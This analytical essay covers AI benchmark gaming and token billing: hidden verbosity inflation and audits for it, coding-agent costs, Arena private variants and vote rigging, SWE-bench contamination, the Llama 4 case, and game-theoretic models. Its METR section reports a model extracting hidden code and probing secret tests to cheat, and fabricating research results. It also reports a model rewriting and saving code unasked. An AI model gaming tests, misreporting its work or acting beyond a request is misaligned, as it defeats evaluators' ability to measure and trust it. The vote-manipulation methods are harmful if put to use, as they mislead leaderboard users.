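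The 19% figure describes a simulation that assumed a markup and a value for each correct answer. The loss was tiny for the reasoning models, which are closer to what developers now sell. But that market had fewer providers and only five compute levels, so it may understate the problem.

As a remedy, the researchers propose an auction. A customer submits sample tasks to an independent platform, and each provider bids a quality and a price. The platform picks the bid with the highest value minus price and sets the payment so that the customer gains as much as the second-best bid offered. The winner's bid price doesn't affect its payment, so each provider does best by choosing the most efficient amount of compute and bidding its true cost.

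In the example, A would win with low compute, and B's best bid would be worth 50 cents to the customer. The customer would pay A $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Total welfare would return to $1.15, but the customer would gain only 50 cents, slightly less than the 55 cents from A's wasteful mode in the ordinary market. The auction removes the waste, but A still lacks serious competition. Customers did better in the simulations, where their gains rose by 29% with the simpler models and 2.8% with the reasoning models.

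Such an auction needs a platform that can check the quality of the work, which is feasible for code with automatic tests but much harder for legal advice or essays. Providers could also collude.

### Sellers who inflate the bill

A dishonest seller can go further and secretly make a model more verbose. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, a September 2026 audit, Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed five ways to do this and tested them on four open models. The simplest adds a hidden instruction to explain at length. Others rewrite the customer's question or retrain the model. Every method made answers at least ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by just under two percentage points.

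The audit relies on how a model ends its answers. At each step, the model may produce a special token that ends the answer. If the probability of that were always 1%, an answer would average 100 tokens, and at 0.1% it would average 1,000. A hidden instruction to write more lowers the probability sharply, but a second such instruction lowers it only a little further. A customer can therefore test a service by asking for a longer answer. The answer should grow much longer if the service has not already inflated its answers, but only slightly longer if it has.

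In their audit, Chen and colleagues ask each service 20 questions twice, once normally and once with an added request for a longer answer. A question scores two points if the request fails to lengthen the answer, one if the answer grows by up to 60%, and none if it grows by more. The audit flags a service when its three highest question scores add up to at least three.

On the open models, the audit detected inflation 85.1% of the time. This figure averages over sellers that inflate anywhere from none to all of their answers, so the audit detects sellers that inflate every answer more often than that. False alarms averaged under 2%, although the rate reached 7.3% for one model given the ordinary instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

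The researchers then audited 15 commercial services that offered OpenAI's GPT models and flagged seven. All 15 were anonymous third-party sellers, so the audit doesn't show whether OpenAI, or any other developer, inflates its own outputs. Chen and colleagues also state that a flag doesn't prove deliberate manipulation.

There are further reasons for caution about the seven flagged services. Six scored three out of six, the minimum for a flag. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, which ten of the 15 services offered. Seven flags assigned at random would all fall among those ten only about 2% of the time. The test flagged none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini.

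Dishonest sellers might prefer to inflate token counts for the newer models. The newer models might also respond less to a request for length, even without tampering. Hidden reasoning could also affect the results if the reported token counts include it, because its length varies between attempts. Chen and colleagues set their thresholds using four open models, none of them a GPT model. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help separate these explanations.

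Sellers can also overcharge by misreporting the number of tokens, without changing the answer. Most text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a seller can claim a split that contains more of them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind raised the count by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. They also cite audits of commercial resellers that found billing errors of up to 62.8%. Customers can't verify the count at all when the tokens belong to hidden reasoning.

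### Where coding agents spend tokens

Among ordinary, honest services, coding agents produce some of the largest bills. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied eight leading models on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench. Two runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, though the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

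Rereading made up the largest part of the bill, even though developers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. Bai and colleagues found that output tokens cost about 80 times as much as these discounted input tokens. An agent's model rereads the earlier conversation, files and program output at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to this record, an agent adds 100,000 tokens over 50 steps but rereads about 2.5 million. Over 100 steps it rereads 9.9 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the rereading. For agents, an unnecessary step can cost more than a wordy answer.

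Accuracy was highest at intermediate cost and lower in the most expensive runs, so high cost is a poor sign of good work. The extra tokens may not have caused the lower accuracy, because an agent that is stuck will usually keep trying, and use more tokens, before it fails. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low cost, while Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy.

The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and on the 100 that all of them failed, so some models are evidently more wasteful than others, whatever the task. But Kimi K2 is an open model, so its developer doesn't collect all the revenue from its long runs. That makes deliberate padding a less plausible explanation than weak search or poor judgement about when to stop.

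Customers would struggle to spot padding. Human experts' difficulty ratings for the tasks were only weakly related to token use, and 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' estimates of their own token use were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the real figures. *Test-Time Compute Games* assumes that fully rational customers know what each provider's answers are worth and cost on average. A company running thousands of similar jobs might learn this, but a programmer with one unusual bug has nothing to compare the bill with.

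In Quesma's experiment with trivial requests, much of the waste came from models guessing what a vague request meant when they could have asked. Its engineer gave 14 models three prompts, "Hi", "WTF" and "commit", and ran each prompt five times per model, for 210 trials in all. In one run, "Hi" led Claude Sonnet 5 to rewrite the program and save the change without being asked. "WTF" led Kimi K2.6 to make 43 tool calls on average. When the prompt was "commit", a clear instruction to save the existing change, every model succeeded every time, and none averaged more than 11 tool calls.

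The differences among Anthropic's models are also evidence against a deliberate billing strategy. In response to "Hi", Claude Fable 5 made about three tool calls, Opus 4.8 made seven, Haiku 4.5 made 21 and Sonnet 5 made 24. Anthropic earns more when any of these models uses more tokens, but only some were wasteful, and the most expensive one made the fewest calls.

A developer would also earn too little from padding its outputs to justify annoying customers. Sonnet's average response to "Hi" cost about six cents in tokens and took 49 seconds. Quesma estimates that the wait cost about 78 cents of a programmer's salary. However, Quesma ran each prompt only five times and used a general-purpose harness instead of the developers' own coding tools.

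Developers could use data they already have to test whether they lengthen outputs to earn more. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models both by the token and by subscription. If the same model reasons for longer on the same task when the customer pays by the token, billing would be a plausible cause. The developers would have to account for different default settings, since subscribers may prefer quick replies and business customers may prefer thorough ones.

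### When employers reward token use

Customers are less likely to punish waste when the person using the model doesn't care about the bill. Some employers gave staff a reason not to care by tracking how many tokens they used and rewarding the heaviest users. Running up token use to meet such incentives is known in slang as tokenmaxxing. The employers wanted people to adopt AI, and token counts are easy to collect, but they don't distinguish a useful program from a pointless one. This is an example of Goodhart's law among customers. An employee with a usage target has little reason to choose a concise model or to stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

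AI developers can profit from extra output without doing anything to lengthen it. If an engineer uses 10 million extra output tokens a month to reach a target, the employer pays an extra $500 a month at Astra's launch price. For a thousand engineers, that is $6 million a year. High revenue from such a customer is poor evidence that the model's work is worth the price.

This spending met resistance in 2026. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had pulled back because of the cost, and advises companies to avoid long contracts. By October, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, was writing about "the decline of tokenmaxxing" and the growing popularity of cheaper models. Marcus (2026), *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, complained that the prospectus omitted the third quarter, whose results might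 have shown a fall in demand.

Parekh reports that Anthropic had shown investors revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter, 45% more than in the second quarter, when it had more than doubled. Growth slowed, as Marcus might have expected, but customers as a group were still spending much more. A slowdown is also normal for a business of that size. Neither Forrester's remark nor Anthropic's total shows how much of the earlier growth came from staff chasing targets.

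### Competition on cost per task

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today will cost under eight cents in a year. This suggests that developers are not free to pad their outputs, because if they were, the cost of a given piece of work should fall slowly or even rise.

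In comparisons that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost. Such gaps also give the developer of the more expensive model a good reason to use fewer tokens or charge less for them.

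Falling costs don't rule out padding. A model could waste a third of its tokens and still be far cheaper than last year's if better chips and methods had cut other costs. Epoch AI also measures the cost of reaching a fixed score, while many customers move to the newest model and give it harder work. The best available result can stay expensive, as with Claude Fable 5.2, even as older results become cheaper to match.

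Anthropic now advertises efficiency to investors as well as customers. In its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, the company states that Opus 5.5 "reduced customer costs per task by approximately 40%" compared with Opus 5. Anthropic's revenue would stay the same if customers ran 67% more tasks. If the whole saving came from a lower price, and the cost of serving each task stayed at 15% of the old price, customers would have to run 89% more tasks for profit to stay the same.

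How customers respond to lower costs is uncertain. Even the highest OpenRouter estimate, 11% more use after a 10% price cut, would leave revenue roughly unchanged, and it partly reflects customers switching sellers. A developer that cuts its costs first can win customers from its rivals even if the total amount of work barely grows. Once rivals catch up, the developer loses that advantage and customers keep the savings.

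## How do developers raise their headline scores?

According to claim 3, developers work to raise their scores. Almost anything that makes a model better also raises its scores, but the critics mean that developers put effort into *G*, the part of a score that isn't ability. The methods range from ordinary research to deception, and evidence that developers use one method doesn't show that they use the others.

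### General training and tuning to the test

The least controversial way to raise a score is to build a better model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta spent nine months rebuilding its model design, training methods and data selection before it released Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta says it can now reach the same capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Such work should raise scores even on tests the company did not target.

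Developers can also tune a model to a specific test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can improve a model's answers to questions like those on Arena. The researchers trained three versions of one small language model for the same number of steps, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge.

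| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed flat or dipped slightly. Some of the gain may not be *G*, because a model can improve by learning to answer people's questions more clearly, and a multiple-choice exam can't measure that.

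Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But by Goodhart's law, a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

Companies that want to train this way need data, and Arena supplies it unevenly. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena replied that the researchers had undercounted open models, which took part in 40.9% of its battles. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the study separates fully open-source models (8.9%) from models that people can download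 but whose training data or code is not public (29.7%). Together, these make up 38.6%.

### Harness and effort settings

A developer can also raise a model's score without changing the model, by changing the harness, the software that runs it on the test. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record on that benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. A good choice of harness could therefore raise a model's score by more than the whole industry raised the record in half a year.

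Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code for testing how much a model can do. It warns that a developer who adjusts the harness separately for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. But a standard setup can also be unfair. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, differed by 23 percentage points between its own connection to the model and the format that most companies support.

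Developers may also run only part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 tasks would score 66.8% if it failed the other 23, so leaving them out could have raised the score by about three points at most.

Developers have fewer choices in how they run simpler tests. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, match those from independent runs. This is good evidence that developers don't make up their results.

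Effort settings can change the apparent size of an improvement. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 as a single model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5. In "ultra mode", which divides the work among several agents, Sol scored 91.9, increasing its lead from 0.8 points to 3.9. OpenAI reported both of Sol's results, so readers could see how much of the lead came from the extra agents.

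### Private testing and selective reporting

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. Arena shares the results with them privately and doesn't publish scores for models they never release. A company can therefore test many variants and release the one with the best score.

Singh and colleagues analyzed two million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. In battles they collected from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Meta had 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding is included. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The true totals could be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of battles from those three months.

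Choosing the best score is misleading even when the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus an error, and the highest of several ratings usually has a positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, the best of ten ratings will on average be 1.54σ too high. With a standard error of 10 points, that is about 15 points. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

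| Equally good variants | Average excess, standard error 5 | Average excess, standard error 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 22 points |

A 15-point lead on Arena means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 52% of the time, but it can move a model up several places. When Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. That is true, and because scores vary this much by chance, a company that may keep the better of two has an unfair advantage.

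The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, and these can't both be right. Arena argues in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own simulation, which started from real votes, produced an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The table gives the same figure for 50 variants and a standard error of 5, so luck alone could plausibly account for Arena's 11 points but not for 100.

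Variants can also differ in ways that voters care about, and Arena thinks a benchmark should help developers find the best one. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it called optimising for the preferences of millions of people "a positive thing". This defence is fair if voters prefer the variant that works better, but choosing one they prefer for its tone or layout may raise *G* more than *Q*.

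Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for the AI company Cohere since January 2025. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this, and said they had submitted private variants only for the study.

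Arena has changed some of its rules. Since September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. It also keeps a public list of models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private result and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. The rules in force in October 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither of these and still allow developers to test multiple variants and withdraw them.

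Fresh votes shrink the error, as Arena argued. Suppose a model leaves private testing with 3,000 votes and a score 15 points too high. If the old votes still count, the excess falls to 7.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 3 points after 12,000. But the launch announcement comes out before most of those votes, and few people will check the score again a month later. The current rules also allow Arena to list a model after only 1,000 votes, a third as many, which would raise Arena's 11-point figure to about 19.

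### Contamination and the decline of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can lose its value without anyone choosing to cheat. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with flaws. Developers then used it widely in their model launches.

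In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests require details that the task description doesn't mention. One fails unless the repair contains a function called `get_annotation`, although a programmer could fix the bug without it. Other tests check for repairs to bugs that the description leaves out.

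These flaws affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks would score about 84%, and could score much higher only by guessing what the tests required or already knowing it. The record at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had already learned answers to benchmark tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model's hidden reasoning included a setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks accounted for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the record had risen in six months.

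OpenAI looked for contamination more broadly by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair exactly from a short extract of the task's description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced part of a task's text and repair from only the task's ID.

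This shows that the training data was contaminated, but not that the companies intended it. The bugs and their repairs are on public websites, whose content developers copy in bulk for training, and a company would have to make an effort to exclude them. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its account is more believable because its own model had also memorised repairs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

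OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although it found some contamination there too. The cases were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a rating of 1417 on Arena. That rating was for an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download.

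Arena responded within days. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the submitted model to suit human preferences, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the submitted version's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then tested the released version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below several rival companies' models, most of which had been out for some time.

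Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that Arena had no explicit rule against customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers had no notice that the downloadable model would perform differently.

An anonymous post on a Chinese website, apparently by someone who had resigned from Meta, made a more serious accusation, still unproven, that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the final stage of training. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* calls the author a "supposed" whistleblower. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said the claims were "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

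Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more critical on leaving the company. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun had played almost no part in the Llama project after its first version and was leaving after disagreements with the company, so he was not a neutral, first-hand witness. However, Kahn writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise scores in particular areas.

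LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reports that by November LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave.

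Critics also thought Llama 4 was a poor model, which could have led to the shake-up regardless of the scores. When Meta launched Muse Spark a year later, it published results that trailed its rivals', such as 89.5% on GPQA Diamond against 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also acknowledged weaknesses in coding and long agentic tasks.

The Maverick case is the clearest public evidence of misleading conduct. The company advertised a score from one model while giving people another. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rating was misled, but I know of no measurement of how much this harmed them.

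### Rigging the votes

Developers could also manipulate the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to test how easy this would be.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength ξ such that

P(A beats B) = e^(ξ_A) / (e^(ξ_A) + e^(ξ_B)).

The models' strength scores depend on one another, so model A's rank can change because of votes between other models. Someone who wants A to overtake model B can vote against B whenever it meets a third model. A developer can also enter copies of a model that loses to A and usually beats B more often than it beats B's other rivals, which lowers B's score more than A's. Supporters of A can also write prompts that suit it. For example, extra battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Votes on such prompts can be sincere, so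 a filter for dishonest voters may not catch them.

Dishonest voting raised models by up to 20 places, while extra copies and chosen prompts each raised them by up to 15. Extra copies and chosen prompts together raised one model by 45 places. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

The researchers did not try this on the live leaderboard, for ethical reasons. The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast, so the same small gain would take up to about 100,000 votes on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million. Arena's rankings for code and search are closer in size to the test data. Dishonest voters also have to work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. The study shows that manipulation is possible, but it does not show that any developer has done it.

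Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Fleisig and colleagues suggest further defences, such as verified accounts and equal weight for different groups of prompts. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this formula, the largest gain from extra copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

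### When the model does the cheating

A score can also be too high because the model found a way around the test. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

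METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests were checking. The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
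|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

This differs from Meta's conduct in the Llama 4 case, because METR chose the tasks and the harness, and nothing suggests that OpenAI told Sol to cheat. A developer could still be partly responsible if its training rewards a model for passing tests by any means, because the model may learn to exploit them. A developer would also be gaming the score if it knew about the exploits and published the result without correcting for them. METR adds that the wording of its instructions may affect how often models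 cheat.

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in its safety documentation that Sol had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. A company that only wanted the highest possible score would have had little reason to disclose this. However, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

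### Restraint and what outsiders cannot see

Developers showed some restraint in several of these cases. OpenAI disclosed the harness behind its ARC-AGI-3 score and gave up a benchmark on which its model had an undeserved advantage. Meta published unflattering results for Muse Spark. But evaluators made many of the corrections. METR counts cheating as failure, and Arena tested the Maverick model that people could download. In July 2026 Arena also recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from July 1 onwards. Epoch AI notes that when agents can search the web during a test, evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites, because some sites contain the answers.

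Outsiders mostly can't see what a developer trained on. A model that reproduces a benchmark's answers was trained on them, but training on thousands of similar tasks may leave no such evidence. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer chose its harness before or after seeing the scores, or how many results it left out. Even staff may struggle to distinguish general improvement from tuning for a benchmark, especially if they feel that rivals leave them no choice but to tune.

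It is also hard to check that a released closed model is the one that was tested. Arena could run the released Maverick because Meta had published it for download, but closed models reach Arena through the developer's own service. For models that appear on Arena before their public release, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical. It removes a model if the versions differ, but only if it finds the difference.

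Arena could more easily disclose the number of private variants, since it knows how many each developer has tested under anonymous labels and how many votes each variant received. If it published those numbers beside every launch score, readers could estimate how much of the score was likely due to luck.

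## Can a developer afford not to tune for the test?

A developer that doesn't tune its models for benchmarks may lose business to rivals whose models are worse but score higher. The risk depends on the reward for a higher rank, the cost of tuning, and how rivals respond. Researchers can analyze simplified versions of this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Such an analysis can show why a developer would tune for a test, but not that any developer has done so.

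### Rewards for measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks, some harder to measure than others. Their example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

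In most of their analysis, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, however it is divided among tasks. A higher reward for one task then draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurements.

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers to divide between improving a model's coding and getting it to ask useful questions. Each skill's value to users is 10 times the square root of the number of researchers working on it, so each added researcher helps less than the one before. An even split gives users a total value of about 141. If benchmarks mean the developer earns twice as much per unit of value from coding as from asking questions, its most profitable split is 80 researchers on coding and 20 on questions, which lowers the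 total value to users to about 134.

But the higher reward may also lead the developer to hire more researchers. With more than 111, split in the same way, users would be better off than they were at the start. Benchmarks can therefore draw effort away from unmeasured qualities without harming users overall. The loss is also smaller if each kind of work also improves the results of the other, for example if better reasoning improves both the code and the questions.

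Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. An AI company could similarly give a team that works on unmeasured qualities its own budget. A fixed wage has no equivalent here, because nobody sets the pay of AI developers as a group. Customers and investors decide what a high rank is worth, and a benchmark's owner can change only the test.

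### A contest that doesn't settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, modelled competition between developers on a benchmark. Each developer's model has a hidden quality θ, which the other developers know but the benchmark's owner doesn't. Each developer then chooses an effort *e* to spend on tuning for the test. The score depends on both θ and *e*, and extra tuning raises it by less and less. The developer's payoff is

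payoff = *R*(rank) − *c*(*e*),

where *R* is the reward for the model's rank and *c* is the cost of tuning.

A Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is a set of definite effort levels that no developer would want to change on its own. The researchers proved that in any such equilibrium, nobody tunes and the models rank in order of quality. No such equilibrium exists if even one developer could overtake the model directly above its own by spending less than the higher rank would bring in.

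Suppose developer A leads developer B by 2 points, each extra point costs 1, and first place earns 10 while second place earns nothing. Developers add whole points, and A wins ties because it has the better model. Each step below is a new release, and both developers have to pay for tuning again each time.

| Step | Points A adds | Points B adds | Leader | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
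| Nobody tunes | 0 | 0 | A | 10 | 0 |
| B overtakes | 0 | 3 | B | 0 | 7 |
| A answers | 1 | 3 | A | 9 | −3 |
| B overtakes again | 1 | 4 | B | −1 | 6 |
| Several releases later | 7 | 9 | A | 3 | −9 |
| B gives up | 7 | 0 | A | 3 | 0 |
| A relaxes | 0 | 0 | A | 10 | 0 |

Once A has added 7 points, B would need to add 10 to regain the lead, which would cost as much as the prize, so B gives up. A is now paying 7 to stay ahead of a rival that has stopped tuning, so A stops too. B can then win the prize of 10 by spending 3, and the cycle restarts.

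The cycle stops if overtaking costs more than 10. If each point cost 4, B would have to pay 12 for its 3 points. B would stay second, and A would have no reason to tune.

The theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random. The example has one if developers can add fractions of a point. Each developer doesn't tune its model 20% of the time, and otherwise aims for a score between 2 and 10 points above B's starting point, with every score in that range equally likely. B then comes first 48% of the time despite having the worse model. On average, A spends 3.2 and B spends 4.8, a total of 8 out of the 10 they are competing for.

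A's average payoff is 2, compared with 10 if neither developer tuned, and B's is zero either way. But A can't get the 10 by refusing to tune, because B would then spend just over 2 at every release and always win. In this example, tuning gains the developers nothing on average and makes the ranking almost useless to customers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome. They estimated the cost of tuning on some open models but did not measure what a higher rank is worth, although the race to tune depends on large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks. One passage in the paper attributes the race to flat rewards, but the theorem implies the opposite. If buyers use a leaderboard to shortlist five models and then run their own tests, the largest jump in reward is between sixth and fifth place, and developers near the top have less reason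 to compete for first. If the reward falls gradually from rank to rank, developers at every rank have less reason to try to overtake the one above.

Overtaking a rival takes the least effort when scores are close together. Chen and colleagues expect close scores on old benchmarks that most leading models nearly solve, and on new ones that almost every model fails. Their model leaves out luck in the scores and uncertainty about rivals, either of which could make a developer more cautious or more aggressive. It also treats quality as a single number, whereas *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their investment among several capabilities.

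### Training every model before the test

A benchmark's owner can't reduce the reward for a high rank, so Chen and colleagues propose making it harder for one model to overtake another. Under their method, tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same task data before testing it. A developer gains little from having already tuned its model, because its rivals' models get the same training and further training improves a tuned model less.

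The researchers tried this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used each model's size as a stand-in for its hidden quality. Without any training by the evaluator, a developer would need only 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to change the ranking. After 3,000 training steps by the evaluator, the developer would need at least 384,668 extra steps.

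The gap is large because the fitted scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training, so each further gain requires multiplying the number of steps. Going from no training to 18 steps multiplies 1 + *e* by 19. A model that has already trained for 3,000 steps needs about 54,000 more for the same multiplication. The researchers' estimate is even higher. In their experiments, larger models also tended to make better use of extra training.

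The researchers calculated the 384,668 steps from fitted curves and did not train a model for that long. The figure also leaves out the reward for overtaking. It amounts to about 3.1 million training examples, which a large company might well pay for if first place brought in millions of dollars. On another of the nine benchmarks, HellaSwag, no amount of training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so developers would have had no reason to tune for it. Chen and colleagues expect real competitors to be closer in quality than these models were.

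They don't discuss closed commercial models, which are the main subject of the critics' argument. An evaluator can download and train an open model. To train a closed one, it would need the developer's cooperation:

- The developer could offer training as an online service, but it would control the process and could see the task data.
- The developer could do the training itself, but the evaluator would have to trust that it did no more than agreed.
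- The developer could hand a copy of the model to a neutral laboratory.

The last option has a precedent. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on secret data under the same conditions. But an AI developer would have to hand over one of its most valuable assets, and the laboratory would need enough computing power to train it.

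The evaluator also needs suitable training data, and many current benchmarks consist only of test questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a variant based on reinforcement learning that requires no separate training data. The variant made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely, much as the original method does. But the evaluator still has to train each model, so the variant doesn't solve the access problem.

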